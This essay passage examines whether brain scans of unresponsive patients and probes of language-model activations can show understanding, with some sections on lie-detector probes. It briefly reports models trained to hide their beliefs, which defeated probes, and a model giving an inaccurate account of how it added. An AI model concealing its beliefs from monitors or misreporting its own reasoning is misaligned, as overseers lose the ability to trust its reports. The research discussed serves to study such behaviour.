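In Becker and colleagues' experiment, a strong feeling of insight accompanied 65.3 per cent of right answers and 40.5 per cent of wrong ones, so its Bayes factor as evidence of a right answer is 65.3/40.5 ≈ 1.6. If an answer is as likely to be right as wrong, learning that it came with this feeling raises the probability that it is right from 50 to about 62 per cent. A brain signal that occurred whenever someone reported the feeling, and never otherwise, would be a perfect marker of reported insight, but in this experiment it would be weaker evidence of a right answer than activity in Broca's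 area is of language.

A neuroscientist could object that tests of understanding have the same problem. Poldrack himself says that inferences from behaviour to mental processes have the same limits as inferences from scans. A teacher who sees B write 41, 55, 71 and concludes that he understands also seems to need to know how often pupils who don't understand write the same numbers.

She needs some idea of how often pupils copy or guess, but she can get it by testing them again, alone and on a new series. If a pupil meets all the usual criteria, there is no further standard of understanding for him to fail. Someone who sees only a gamma burst can still apply a further standard by asking the person for the answer.

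## Brain scans of patients who cannot respond

A patient in a vegetative state cannot tell anyone whether she understands. She has periods of sleep and wakefulness, but she does nothing that a doctor could confidently call voluntary. Nachev and Hacker (2010), in *Covert cognition in the persistent vegetative state*, point out that doctors make this diagnosis from behaviour alone, and that the underlying brain damage may differ greatly between patients. The diagnosis therefore leaves open whether she understands nothing of what people say to her, or understands a good deal and is unable to show it. In the second case she resembles Putnam's super-spartans, except that they choose to suppress signs of their pain.

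If a scan can show that such a patient understands, a marker seems to have taken over completely from the usual criteria.

### Tennis and the rooms of a house

Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, used fMRI to scan a 23-year-old woman five months after a traffic accident. Doctors had diagnosed her as vegetative. During the scan, the researchers told her at some times to imagine playing tennis and at others to imagine walking through the rooms of her home. Each task lasted 30 seconds, and they told her to relax between tasks.

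After the tennis instruction, activity rose in her supplementary motor area, which is involved in planning movements. After the house instruction, it rose in regions that people use when they think about places, including the parahippocampal gyrus. Twelve healthy volunteers showed the same two patterns when they followed the same instructions. Owen and colleagues concluded that she had decided to cooperate and was aware of herself and her surroundings.

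The researchers claimed more than that the patient understood two sentences. But if she did what they asked each time, she understood the sentences at least in the way that the builder's assistant in Wittgenstein's example understands "Slab!"

Two comments in the same journal questioned whether she had done anything. Greenberg (2007), in *Comment on “Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State”*, pointed out that each instruction ended with the name of the thing to be imagined. Hearing "tennis" might trigger activity in the motor area without any decision by the patient, and she might have heard the instruction as an ordinary sentence or not understood it at all. He proposed playing her "Sharleen was playing tennis", which contains no instruction. He also suggested "Imagine visiting the rooms in your home after playing tennis". If she understood this sentence, the regions for places should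 respond, but if she was reacting to the last word, the motor area should respond.

Nachev and Husain (2007), in a comment with the same title, suggested comparing "imagine playing tennis" with "do not imagine playing tennis". The original experiment compared the first instruction with "relax", which shares no words with it. If the brain reacted the same way with and without "not", it would be reacting to the topic of the sentence, like the N400 to sparrows and vehicles. They also doubted that the patient's response could be called a decision. If her brain had not responded, Owen and colleagues would have concluded that she was unaware, without considering that she might have refused.

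Owen and colleagues argued in a published reply that a word by itself produces only a brief response, whereas the patient's activity continued for the full 30 seconds, until she heard the instruction to rest. They also reported that in healthy people, sentences such as "The man enjoyed playing tennis" did not produce sustained activity in these regions.

This is a good answer to the claim that the word "tennis" would produce the same response in anyone, but a weaker one to the claim that the word produced the response in her, since an injury might leave a brain unable to stop a response once it has begun. The evidence about how long such responses last came from healthy people, and part of the experiment's purpose was to find out whether her brain worked like theirs.

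### Is your father's name Alexander?

Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2010), in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*, gave the same two imagery tasks to 54 patients. Doctors had classed 23 as vegetative and 31 as minimally conscious, meaning they showed some signs of awareness but not reliably. Five patients, four from the vegetative group, produced the right activity for each task. Doctors then re-examined these five at the bedside and found some sign of awareness in three and none in the other two.

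The researchers then asked one of the five, a man injured about five years earlier, six yes-or-no questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. They told him to imagine tennis for one answer and the house for the other. On five of the questions, his brain activity matched the correct answer. On the sixth, he showed too little activity in the relevant regions for the researchers to read any answer. He was one of the patients who showed slight, inconsistent signs of awareness when examined later, but nobody had managed to communicate with him at the bedside.

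This experiment deals with Greenberg's objection much better than the first one did. The cue to begin imagining was always the word "answer", whether the right answer was yes or no, so it could not have determined which region became active. The questions did not mention tennis or houses either. To produce the correct activity, the man had to take in the question, know the answer, and remember which kind of imagining stood for it.

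Someone choosing at random would get all five answers right once in 2⁵ = 32 attempts on average. That is not very rare, and more questions would have made the result stronger. The chance of getting ten out of ten would be about one in a thousand, and twenty out of twenty about one in a million.

The man's brain activity served as a response, much as a nod would, and a nod isn't itself understanding. We have grounds for saying that he understood the question because he answered it correctly. The researchers could find out from his family which answers were correct, without knowing anything about his brain.

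The researchers did use healthy people to establish which brain activity meant "yes" and which meant "no". They had asked 16 healthy volunteers three questions each in the same way, and read every answer correctly from the scans. Because the volunteers could also speak, the researchers could check that a volunteer whose motor area was active meant "yes". But the patient's answers could have been checked even if nobody knew what the motor area does. If he had imagined chopping wood instead of playing tennis, he would still have told the researchers his father's name, as long as he produced one pattern whenever the answer was yes and a different one whenever it was no.

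The first experiment relied more on comparison with the volunteers, because Owen and colleagues had no answers to check. Their evidence was that the patient's brain activity changed with the instruction in the same way as the volunteers' did. This was still an active test, because the instruction set what counted as following it correctly. If the patient's motor area had responded to the house instruction and the regions for places to the tennis instruction, the researchers would have had a reason to doubt that she understood.

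### Reactions to speech

The woman in the first experiment had also heard sentences while doing nothing. Some contained words with two meanings, such as "The creak came from a beam in the ceiling". Areas towards the sides of her brain responded more to speech than to matched noise, and an area at the left front responded more to the ambiguous sentences than to ordinary ones. Healthy people showed both effects, the second presumably because they had to do extra work to figure out which meanings of "creak" and "beam" were intended.

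Owen and colleagues did not treat this as proof that she was aware, because people can process some aspects of speech without awareness. It doesn't prove that she understood the sentences either, because she was given no task that she could get right or wrong. If the area at the front of her brain had not responded, nobody would have said that she had misunderstood the sentence about the ceiling.

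A passive reaction of this kind is a symptom of comprehension in Wittgenstein's sense, meaning that experience has shown the two to occur together. Researchers have to establish that connection by studying people who can speak, and this includes finding out how often the reaction occurs in people who don't understand. Davis, Coleman and colleagues (2007), in *Dissociating speech perception and comprehension at reduced levels of awareness*, obtained some of this evidence by sedating healthy volunteers. The volunteers' brains still responded differently to speech and noise under deep sedation, but the additional response to ambiguous sentences was already absent under light sedation. The response to speech is therefore poor evidence that someone understands a sentence, and the response to ambiguity is better evidence. The researchers could rank the two only because they already had good reason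 to think that sedated people understand less of what they hear.

Even a very rich passive reaction has this limitation. In *A common neural code for similar conscious experiences in different individuals*, Naci, Cusack and colleagues (2014) showed a short Alfred Hitchcock film to healthy people and to a man who had been unresponsive for 16 years. Activity at the front of his brain rose and fell with theirs as the plot developed. It is hard to see how this could happen if he took in only light and noise. But the researchers knew this activity was related to following the plot from healthy viewers' reports and performance on other tasks. In the film, a boy carries a real revolver that the adults around him take for a toy. If the man also took it for a toy, no one could detect his mistake from the recording without already knowing how such a mistake appears in a scan.

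### A test with no standard

Nachev and Hacker think that inferences from a scan to a patient's covert thoughts are invalid even in active tests, at least in the form that Owen and colleagues gave them. Their first objection, which Poldrack also made about reverse inference, is that other mental processes may produce the same activity. They point out that the supplementary motor area becomes active when people imagine almost any action, watch others act, or even refrain from acting. A woman who was told to imagine tennis but imagined chess might show the same activity without having obeyed.

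Nachev and Hacker consider the reply, suggested by Poldrack's use of Bayes' rule, that the inference doesn't have to be deductively valid because it may be enough that understanding is the best explanation. If the grass is wet in the morning, we can infer that it rained without first ruling out that a herd of cows urinated on it. But we can do this because we know how often rain and cows wet the grass. Nobody knows how often the tennis pattern occurs in vegetative patients who understand nothing, and we can't estimate it from healthy people, because the question is how the patients differ from them.

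Their third argument is the most important for neural markers in general. A chemist can check whether a golden glitter is a reliable sign of gold by comparing it with a better test on many minerals, and will soon find that pyrite glitters too. A researcher also needs a better test to check whether a brain pattern is a reliable sign that a vegetative patient is in pain, or understands, or imagines tennis. But the reference standard was behaviour, and these patients show none, so nobody can count how often the marker is right or wrong.

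Nachev and Hacker argue that the simplest explanation of brain activity without behaviour is that the two are no longer linked. Their example is patients with damage towards the back of one side of the brain, who can see an object on their affected side but miss it when another object appears at the same moment on the other side. These patients' visual areas still respond strongly to the object they say they did not see. If the patients had been unable to speak, a researcher using the reasoning of Owen and colleagues would have concluded that they saw it.

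Finally, they imagine an "asymptotic perseverator", a patient who can only repeat an activity after one instruction until the next arrives. They compare him to a keyboard with sticky keys. He would produce 30 seconds of tennis activity and stop on hearing "relax".

The example of the unseen object is strong evidence against trusting passive reactions, because the visual areas were reacting to something in front of the patient's eyes. It is weaker evidence against active tests, because the tennis activity had to come in response to a spoken instruction and, in the later experiment, to a question that the patient could answer only by remembering his own past. Perseveration would explain why activity continues for 30 seconds, but not why the right activity begins after the word "answer", when the same word had also introduced the other activity.

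The best answer to the argument about standards comes mostly from Nachev and Hacker themselves. In the second half of their paper, they accept that a patient could communicate by using brain activity as a code, as locked-in patients do by blinking. The writer Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a book by blinking, and they say they would have drawn the same conclusion about his mental powers if he had used a neural code. If so, we can judge patients who cannot move by the standard we use for anyone else, which is whether their answers are correct, make sense and fit together. A researcher can find out whether the patient's father was called Alexander, even though she cannot find out whether the patient pictured a grass court or a clay one.

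Their argument works against using the tennis pattern as a marker of a private act of imagining, which nobody can check in these patients. But the researchers can still use the pattern as a signal, because they can check what the man says with it.

Nachev and Hacker say that a computer program could easily answer six simple questions about major events in someone's past, and that we should conclude only that the patient has the minimal powers the answers require. They are right to limit the conclusion, because a man who can say whether his father is called Alexander may be unable to follow a conversation about his own treatment. A doctor would have to test that separately. But the comparison leaves out where the program would get its answers. Someone would have to type in the father's name, as Block's programmers had to write out every conversation in advance, whereas the patient learned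 it in the ordinary way.

They also worry that when a coded answer is wrong, nobody can tell whether the patient made a mistake about the facts or about the code. Spelling out words would help, because there are nearly 12 million (26⁵) strings of five letters, and a patient who spelled "water" would almost certainly have meant to. With yes-or-no questions, researchers could reverse the code. Suppose that imagining tennis means "yes" and a man indicates, wrongly, that his father's name is Thomas. The researchers then tell him that tennis means "no" and repeat the question. If he believes that his father is called Thomas, he will imagine the house this time. If he imagines tennis after every question, his answer will change to "no". Reversing the code would separate these two mistakes, though not every possible one.

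They also claim that a marker must be validated on patients in the same state as those under study. Taken strictly, this would prevent anyone from extending a test to a new kind of case. Researchers who favour the natural-kind strategy recommend extending tests in small steps. Here, a marker could be tested on the many patients who have severe brain injuries but can still squeeze a hand when asked, because they are much more like vegetative patients than healthy volunteers are.

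### When healthy people fail

EEG is cheaper than fMRI and can be used at the bedside, so Cruse, Chennu and colleagues tried it with 16 vegetative patients and 12 healthy volunteers in *Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state* (2011). In some blocks they asked people to imagine squeezing their right hand each time they heard a tone, and in others to imagine moving their toes. They trained a computer program to distinguish the two tasks from the EEG, then tested it on recordings not used in training. For three of the 16 patients, the program was right between 61 and 78 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Cruse and colleagues concluded that these three had followed the instructions.

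Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the recordings and found no reliable evidence that any of the three had done so. The original statistical test had treated the response to each tone as separate evidence, but responses recorded close together tend to resemble each other anyway, for example because the patient is drowsy or an electrode has slipped. If a patient was drowsier during the blocks about toes, a program could tell the blocks apart without detecting any imagining. Goldfine and colleagues also found signs of muscle activity in the patients' recordings. Cruse and colleagues defended their conclusions.

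The objection to the statistics seems right, but it leaves the three patients' understanding unproved rather than disproved. A stricter test produces fewer false positives, but it usually also misses more people who are doing what they were asked. Nachev and Hacker note that either kind of error can be cruel. A family may be given false hope, or may come to believe that they agreed to end treatment for someone who was still aware.

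Even by the original, more lenient analysis, the program failed to detect three of the 12 healthy volunteers. Nobody concluded that these three did not understand "imagine squeezing your right hand", since they could talk about it before and after the recording. They may have imagined the movement weakly, or their EEG may have been noisy. With so few volunteers, we can only say that the true failure rate is probably between 5 and 57 per cent. If the rate is 25 per cent, and the test works as well on injured brains as on healthy ones, the test will miss about ten out of 40 unresponsive patients who understand the instruction and try to follow it.

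Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, combined results from 353 brain-injured adults at six centres in several countries. The patients had received instructions, such as to imagine a movement, during fMRI, EEG or both.

| Response to spoken commands at the bedside | Response to commands in the scan or EEG | No response in the scan or EEG | Total |
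|---|---|---|---|
| None that doctors could observe | 60 (25%) | 181 | 241 |
| Observable | 43 (38%) | 69 | 112 |

The result in the first row attracted the most attention. One in four of the patients who showed no response at the bedside (60 of 241) appeared to be following commands covertly. Chance is unlikely to account for all of them. A test that wrongly detects a response in 5 per cent of patients who are not following commands would give about 12 false results among 241 patients. False results would be more likely in patients who had several tests, but 60 is still much more than 12.

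The second row covers 112 people whom doctors had seen follow commands. The tests failed to detect command-following in 69 of them, or 62 per cent. Researchers who treated the tests as the criterion of understanding would have to say that these 69 people did not understand the commands they had obeyed. Bodien and colleagues sensibly treated them as cases the tests had missed.

If patients who follow commands covertly fail the scan as often as patients who follow them openly, and none of the 60 positive results was false, then about 60/0.384 ≈ 156 of the 241 unresponsive patients were following commands, including 96 of the 181 with negative scans. A patient with a negative scan would then be slightly more likely than not to have followed the instructions. These assumptions may well be wrong, since some of the 60 results were probably false, and patients who can respond openly may differ from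 those who can't in ways that affect the scan. But because the scan misses most patients who are known to follow commands, a negative result is only weak evidence that a patient did not follow them.

A scan can find nothing for many reasons. A patient may be asleep, deaf or in pain, may have forgotten the instruction halfway through, or may not want to cooperate. She may also understand ordinary talk but be unable to imagine the same movement repeatedly for several minutes, which healthy volunteers find tiring. A negative scan is strong evidence of a lack of understanding only if no brain with such extensive damage could support understanding, and researchers would have to establish that from other patients.

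Covert responses also help to predict recovery. In *Detection of Brain Activation in Unresponsive Patients with Acute Brain Injury*, Claassen, Doyle and colleagues (2019) used EEG to detect them in 16 of 104 patients within days of a brain injury. A year later, 44 per cent of the 16 could look after themselves for at least eight hours a day, compared with 14 per cent of the others. In a study of 226 patients, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found that sleep spindles, short bursts of rhythmic brain activity normal in healthy sleep, were associated with both covert responses and recovering consciousness.

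A patient's recovery does not confirm that she had understood all along. Nachev and Hacker accept that brain activity might predict recovery, but treat this as a separate question from what the patient can do at the time. They are right to do so, since a less damaged brain may both respond more normally and heal better. Sleep spindles, for example, may be a good sign that a patient will talk again, but nobody would conclude from them that she understands a question.

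## Reading understanding from the internal states of language models

Language models pose nearly the opposite problem from patients who cannot respond. A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It can answer any number of questions, and researchers can record all of its internal activity without the measurement noise of a brain scanner. But people developed the criteria of understanding to judge one another, so it is unclear how much a model's fluent answers show about whether it understands. Some researchers hope to find out from its internal states.

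### How a probe works

A model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. The numbers at each layer are called its activations. A probe is a small, separate program that learns to predict something from the activations alone.

Suppose researchers give a model 1,000 number series and want a probe that detects whether it has grasped the rule. For each series they record the activations, h, and attach a label, which is 1 if the model continues the series correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest kind of probe then calculates

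p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, adds the number b, and uses σ to turn the total into a probability p. For example, with two activations h = (0.5, 2), weights w = (2, 1) and b = −1, the total is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, and p is about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the series labelled 1 and close to 0 for the others. The researchers then test the probe on new series.

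If an assistant accidentally swaps all the labels, training will reverse the sign of every weight and of b, so the total in the example becomes −2 and p falls to 0.12. The new probe fits its labels just as well as the old one did, and nothing in the activations reveals the mistake. The probe detects understanding rather than its absence only because the researchers marked the model's answers and labelled them accordingly.

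### Has the model learned it, or the probe?

A probe may also be accurate because it has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this using the language model ELMo. They trained probes to tell from ELMo's activations which of 45 types, such as noun or verb, each word belonged to. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random number from 1 to 45 and trained the same kinds of probe to predict that number. In their example, "the" and "ran" both got 10, and "cat" got 37. These numbers have nothing to do with English, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's number.

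| Probe | Correct on word types | Correct on random numbers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (linear) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With an extra layer of its own | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe did slightly better on grammar, but it learned the nonsense task almost as well. Its 97.3 per cent on grammar is therefore weak evidence that ELMo had organised words by grammatical type. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, and they recommend probes with high selectivity.

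This control can show that a probe memorises too easily, but not that the labels are wrong or that they fit two properties equally well.

### Truth and the word "not"

That second problem arose when researchers tried to build a lie detector for language models. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using simple sentences about topics such as animals, cities and companies. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes on Meta's LLaMA model. They left one subject out of the training and tested the probes on it. When that subject was scientific facts, the probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the model layer.

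Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes' accuracy on scientific facts fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. On statements about companies, it fell from 72–77 per cent to 43–56 per cent. Even after they added negated statements about companies to the training data, the probes got only 53 to 60 per cent of the negated scientific facts right.

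For example, suppose one activation, t, is +1 when a sentence is true and −1 when it is false. Another, m, is +1 when the two main words belong together, as "sparrow" and "bird" do, and −1 when they don't. In sentences without "not", t and m are always equal, so a probe that uses only m gets every sentence right. Adding "not" changes the sign of t but not of m, so the same probe then gets every sentence wrong. The N400 was misleading in the same way for the sentences about sparrows and vehicles. Nobody has shown that LLaMA contains an activation like m, and Levinstein and Herrmann conclude only that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences.

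More varied sentences would rule out m, but other candidates would remain. A probe might detect that a sentence is true and commonly believed, or that it agrees with textbooks. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe learns to predict labels, which are not always correct. In their data, the claim that humans have five senses is labelled true, though it is at best debatable. If the people who write the labels share the textbooks' mistakes, a probe for agreement with textbooks will score higher than a probe for truth.

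An accurate probe might not show what the model treats as true. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. His forecasts are excellent and come entirely from his uncle, but they aren't his uncle's opinions. A probe might likewise extract information from the activations that the model never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore endorse Harding's proposal that a pattern in the activations represents something only if the pattern carries information about it, is used by the model, and can misrepresent it.

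### Finding a marker without labels

If labels cause these problems, perhaps researchers can do without them. Burns and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that uses only pairs of statements, one the negation of the other. Call the statements x⁺ and x⁻, and let p(x) be the probe's output for x. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + (the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻))².

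The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the statements is true. The second term keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 every time. The formula contains no information about which statement is true, yet Burns and colleagues reported accuracy often above 80 per cent. This looks like a counterexample to the claim that a marker needs an independent criterion.

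When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA, the probes satisfied the formula very well but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. At one layer, the average output was 0.99 for statements without a negation and 0.01 for statements with one. These outputs add up to 1 and are far from 0.5, so they score as nearly perfect on the formula, although the probe had only learned to detect the word "not". A probe for the property "true and commonly believed" would also satisfy the formula, since the probabilities that a statement has this property and that it lacks it add up to 1.

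Levinstein and Herrmann found the failure by comparing the outputs with labels, and Burns and colleagues needed labels to report their successes. So even when researchers find a pattern without labels, they need labels to find out what it marks.

Probes have since improved. *Truth is Universal* cites the failure on negated sentences and describes a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy. In work from the UK's AI Security Institute, researchers tested two probes and two other lie detectors on 13 models trained to hide what they believed. To score the detectors, they first had to establish what each model believed, which they did from its written reasoning. When the researchers had simply told a model to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models, but the probes did much worse on the 13 models trained to hide their beliefs.

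### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025) think that internal evidence can do more than detect single properties. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, they start from the idea that understanding consists in grasping connections, and they distinguish three grades of understanding in language models.

A model has *conceptual understanding* if it connects different appearances of one thing. One example is a pattern that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active when the model received a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or text that mentioned the bridge in any of many languages. When researchers raised the pattern's activity to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

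*State-of-the-world understanding* means connecting concepts into facts and, in some cases, keeping track as the facts change. Li and colleagues trained a small model called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, in which one move can turn over many of the opponent's discs. It learned to produce legal moves, even in games that began with an opening left out of its training. They then trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to test whether the activations encoded the positions of the discs. Simple probes did badly when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty". Nanda and colleagues changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, and simple probes then worked almost perfectly. The information had been in the activations all along, but simple probes could not read it well until the researchers changed the labels.

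Both groups then altered the activations that represented particular discs, and Othello-GPT produced moves that were legal on the altered board. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the model uses the pattern to choose its moves. The experimenters still needed the rules of Othello to tell which moves were legal.

The third grade is *principled understanding*, in which a model replaces memorised facts with a general procedure that produces them. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a network that learned to do sums.

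The standards for all three grades come from philosophers who study human understanding. Beckmann and Queloz cite Wittgenstein's phrase "seeing connections", and they check the network that does sums against conditions from recent work on explanation. For example, its procedure must agree with the facts, unify many cases and give correct answers in new ones. Nobody discovered these conditions inside a network, and B's teacher tests for the last of these when she gives him a new series. Beckmann and Queloz themselves argue that findings about a model's mechanisms bear on understanding only when combined with a theory of what understanding is. Their method therefore resembles Lewis's, in which ordinary judgements specify a role and scientists look for whatever plays it.

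### How a network learned to add

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock, except that the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such problems, and the researchers left some of them out of training.

The network soon memorised the training sums, getting every one right while doing badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent.

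Nanda and colleagues worked out what had changed. The network had come to treat each number as a rotation. A full turn stands for 113, so 55 is a turn of about 175 degrees and 71 a turn of about 226. Together they make 401 degrees, which is one full turn and 41 degrees more, and 41 degrees stands for 13. The network calculates the combined rotation with the formulas for adding angles, such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

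It then gives every possible answer c a score, the cosine of the angle between c and the combined rotation. The right answer, 13, scores 1, but 12 is only about 3 degrees away and scores 0.998, so one circle barely separates them. The network therefore adds the scores from several circles that turn at different speeds. On a circle that turned 40 times as fast, 12 would be 127 degrees away and would score −0.61.

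The new procedure was in place before the network's answers improved. Nanda and colleagues showed this by disabling the rest of the network at various stages of training and testing what remained. The rotating circuit could already do new sums correctly while the whole network still got them wrong, because the memorised answers interfered. This is like the pupil in whom the connection R formed at the 31st word, well before he could read reliably, except that nobody could test R separately from the pupil. Nanda and colleagues could test the circuit alone, and its correct answers gave them good reason to say that it could add before the whole network's answers showed it.

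The network's success on sums it had never seen already shows that it isn't reciting the training sums. But if someone had secretly trained it on all 12,769 sums, we could not tell from a perfect score whether it calculated the answers or looked them up. Lookup is a serious possibility here, because a list like the one in Block's machine would be quite small. The circuit rules this out, because it contains a way of calculating the answers and no list of them. Examining the circuit is even more useful for large language models, since it is hard to be sure that a sum such as 36 + 59 never occurred in their enormous training data. Researchers without access to the circuit could still use longer numbers, because there are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of twenty-digit numbers, far too many for any list.

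Ruling out a list does not establish understanding. The hour hand of a clock also adds by rotating. Five hours after nine o'clock it correctly points to two, but nobody thinks the clock understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that a clockmaker built the rotation into the clock, whereas the network learned it from examples, as a pupil might. That is an important difference in how the network got its ability, but the network still can't explain a sum, find the mistake in someone else's, or use addition to share out a bill. It meets only one criterion of understanding, correct use, and only over a narrow range, so the term "principled understanding" seems too strong.

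The circuit doesn't show that 13 is the right answer either. In ordinary arithmetic 55 + 71 is 126, so 13 is wrong. Like Kripke's "quus", addition modulo 113 agrees with ordinary addition when the numbers are small. Researchers can study the circuit to find out which of the two the network calculates, but whether it has made a mistake depends on which one they meant to teach it.

### Adding by one method and describing another

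In 2025 Anthropic published a study of how one of its language models adds 36 and 59. As Beckmann and Queloz describe it, several mechanisms work at the same time. One estimates that the total is around 92, another computes that it ends in 5, and a third computes that its last two digits are 95. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

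The model may understand addition even though it misdescribed how it reached 95. The schoolbook method it gave correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, and giving that method is one of the ordinary grounds for saying that someone understands the sum. People also misdescribe how they reached an answer. A woman who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 may say that she worked it out from 7 × 7, and she still understands multiplication.

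A more serious worry is that the model's explanation may be unrelated to its calculation. The model may have learned the explanation from textbooks and be able to recite it but not use it. Researchers can test this without examining the model's internal states. They could show the model a pupil's answer of 85 and ask what went wrong. If it replies that the pupil forgot to carry the 1, and can also explain other pupils' mistakes, then it can use the explanation.

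Even when a model contains a circuit that does a task correctly, the circuit may not determine the model's answers. Beckmann and Queloz call models a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some general and some shallow, and give an example from logic. Researchers found a circuit that correctly checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Yet the model accepted a valid argument about apples and edible fruits more readily than an equally valid one that called apples "vegetations" and vegetations "institutions", because other mechanisms were affected by the odd content. Someone who had seen only the circuit would have expected the model to treat the two arguments alike.

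### Tests designed for people

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that success on tests cannot show whether a model relies on general principles or on many shallow tricks. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a different reason for distrusting the tests. A teacher can judge from a few questions whether a pupil understands what a haiku is, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. A pupil who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables instead of five, seven and five will make the same mistake with every haiku, so one or two questions will reveal it.

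Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that classifies every possible example as correct or incorrect, and they call the right interpretation f*. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions such that any human who answers them all correctly must have the interpretation f*. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that no human does, a model may answer all the keystone questions correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

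Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. They then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had correctly defined. The models failed 40 per cent of the time when producing an example and 40 per cent of the time when editing one. When judging whether something was an example, they had a reported failure rate of 55 per cent, but 100 per cent on that scale is what guessing would produce, so they were wrong about 27 per cent of the time. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly said that they didn't rhyme.

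All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates may not hold for current ones. The argument about keystones doesn't depend on the rates, and it helps explain why a few correct steps are enough for B's teacher. She relies on B being human, since a human pupil is unlikely to have learned quus by mistake. A language model, however, might have learned something just as strange as quus.

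Researchers can test whether a model understands without looking inside it, as Mancoridis and colleagues did. The models fell short when asked to use concepts correctly as well as explain them, both of which people ordinarily count as part of understanding. These results show that a definition is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person.

Internal evidence can help researchers decide what to test next. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that it is misleading to set the study of mechanisms against the study of behaviour. Researchers usually start with a behaviour to explain, use behaviour to choose between possible mechanisms, and confirm a mechanism by intervening on it and observing what the model does. If internal evidence showed that a model judged arguments partly by their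 content, for instance, researchers would know to test it on valid arguments with absurd premises.

### Understanding as a status

Some philosophers think that neither running more tests nor finding more circuits could settle whether a model understands. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that when people talk with language models, only the people hold anyone to standards. They decide whether an answer is correct and bear responsibility for relying on it. On this view, committing oneself to a claim means holding a position in a practice whose members can challenge one another, demand reasons and impose penalties. Fenoglio accepts that no behavioural evidence could show that a model holds such a position, and says that the account is meant to have this consequence. A circuit couldn't show it either, since Fenoglio holds that no fact about an isolated system determines whether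 it holds such a position.

This argument is convincing about commitments. If a model recommends a dose of medicine and the patient dies, the doctor who prescribed it can lose her licence, but the model has no licence. Likewise, nobody could tell whether a man is a magistrate by scanning his brain.

It is less convincing about understanding, at least when understanding is an ability. Suppose a chess federation expels a grandmaster. He loses his right to enter its tournaments, but he understands chess as well as he did the day before. Fenoglio could answer that he learned the game from other people, and that without such people there would be no correct or incorrect moves. That is true, but it explains what makes moves correct, whereas understanding chess only requires being able to find them. Fenoglio leaves open whether artificial systems could acquire the standing he describes. If, for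 example, a new law gave a model that standing, it would be odd to say that the same model began to understand addition on the day the law took effect.

### What a model is ready to say

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) thinks researchers should aim to find out what a system believes and wants, not just which concepts are active in it. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Once researchers know which, they also need to know whether the system holds it as a goal, a belief or a supposition. Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log" that records all of a system's most important attitudes over time.

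He also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from those that persist while inactive. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. Chalmers suggests that a network's active attitudes are in its activations and its lasting ones are in its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Understanding a series is more like a lasting attitude, so a probe that reads activations can detect at most that a model is using its understanding at that moment. A negative result would not show that the model lacks understanding.

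Chalmers connects this project to an older one of Lewis's. Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out from them what Karl believes, wants and means. Researchers who study a language model are in nearly the same position, since they can inspect every number in it. They still need principles for determining which physical facts would make it true that a system believes something, and they can't get those principles by collecting more numbers.

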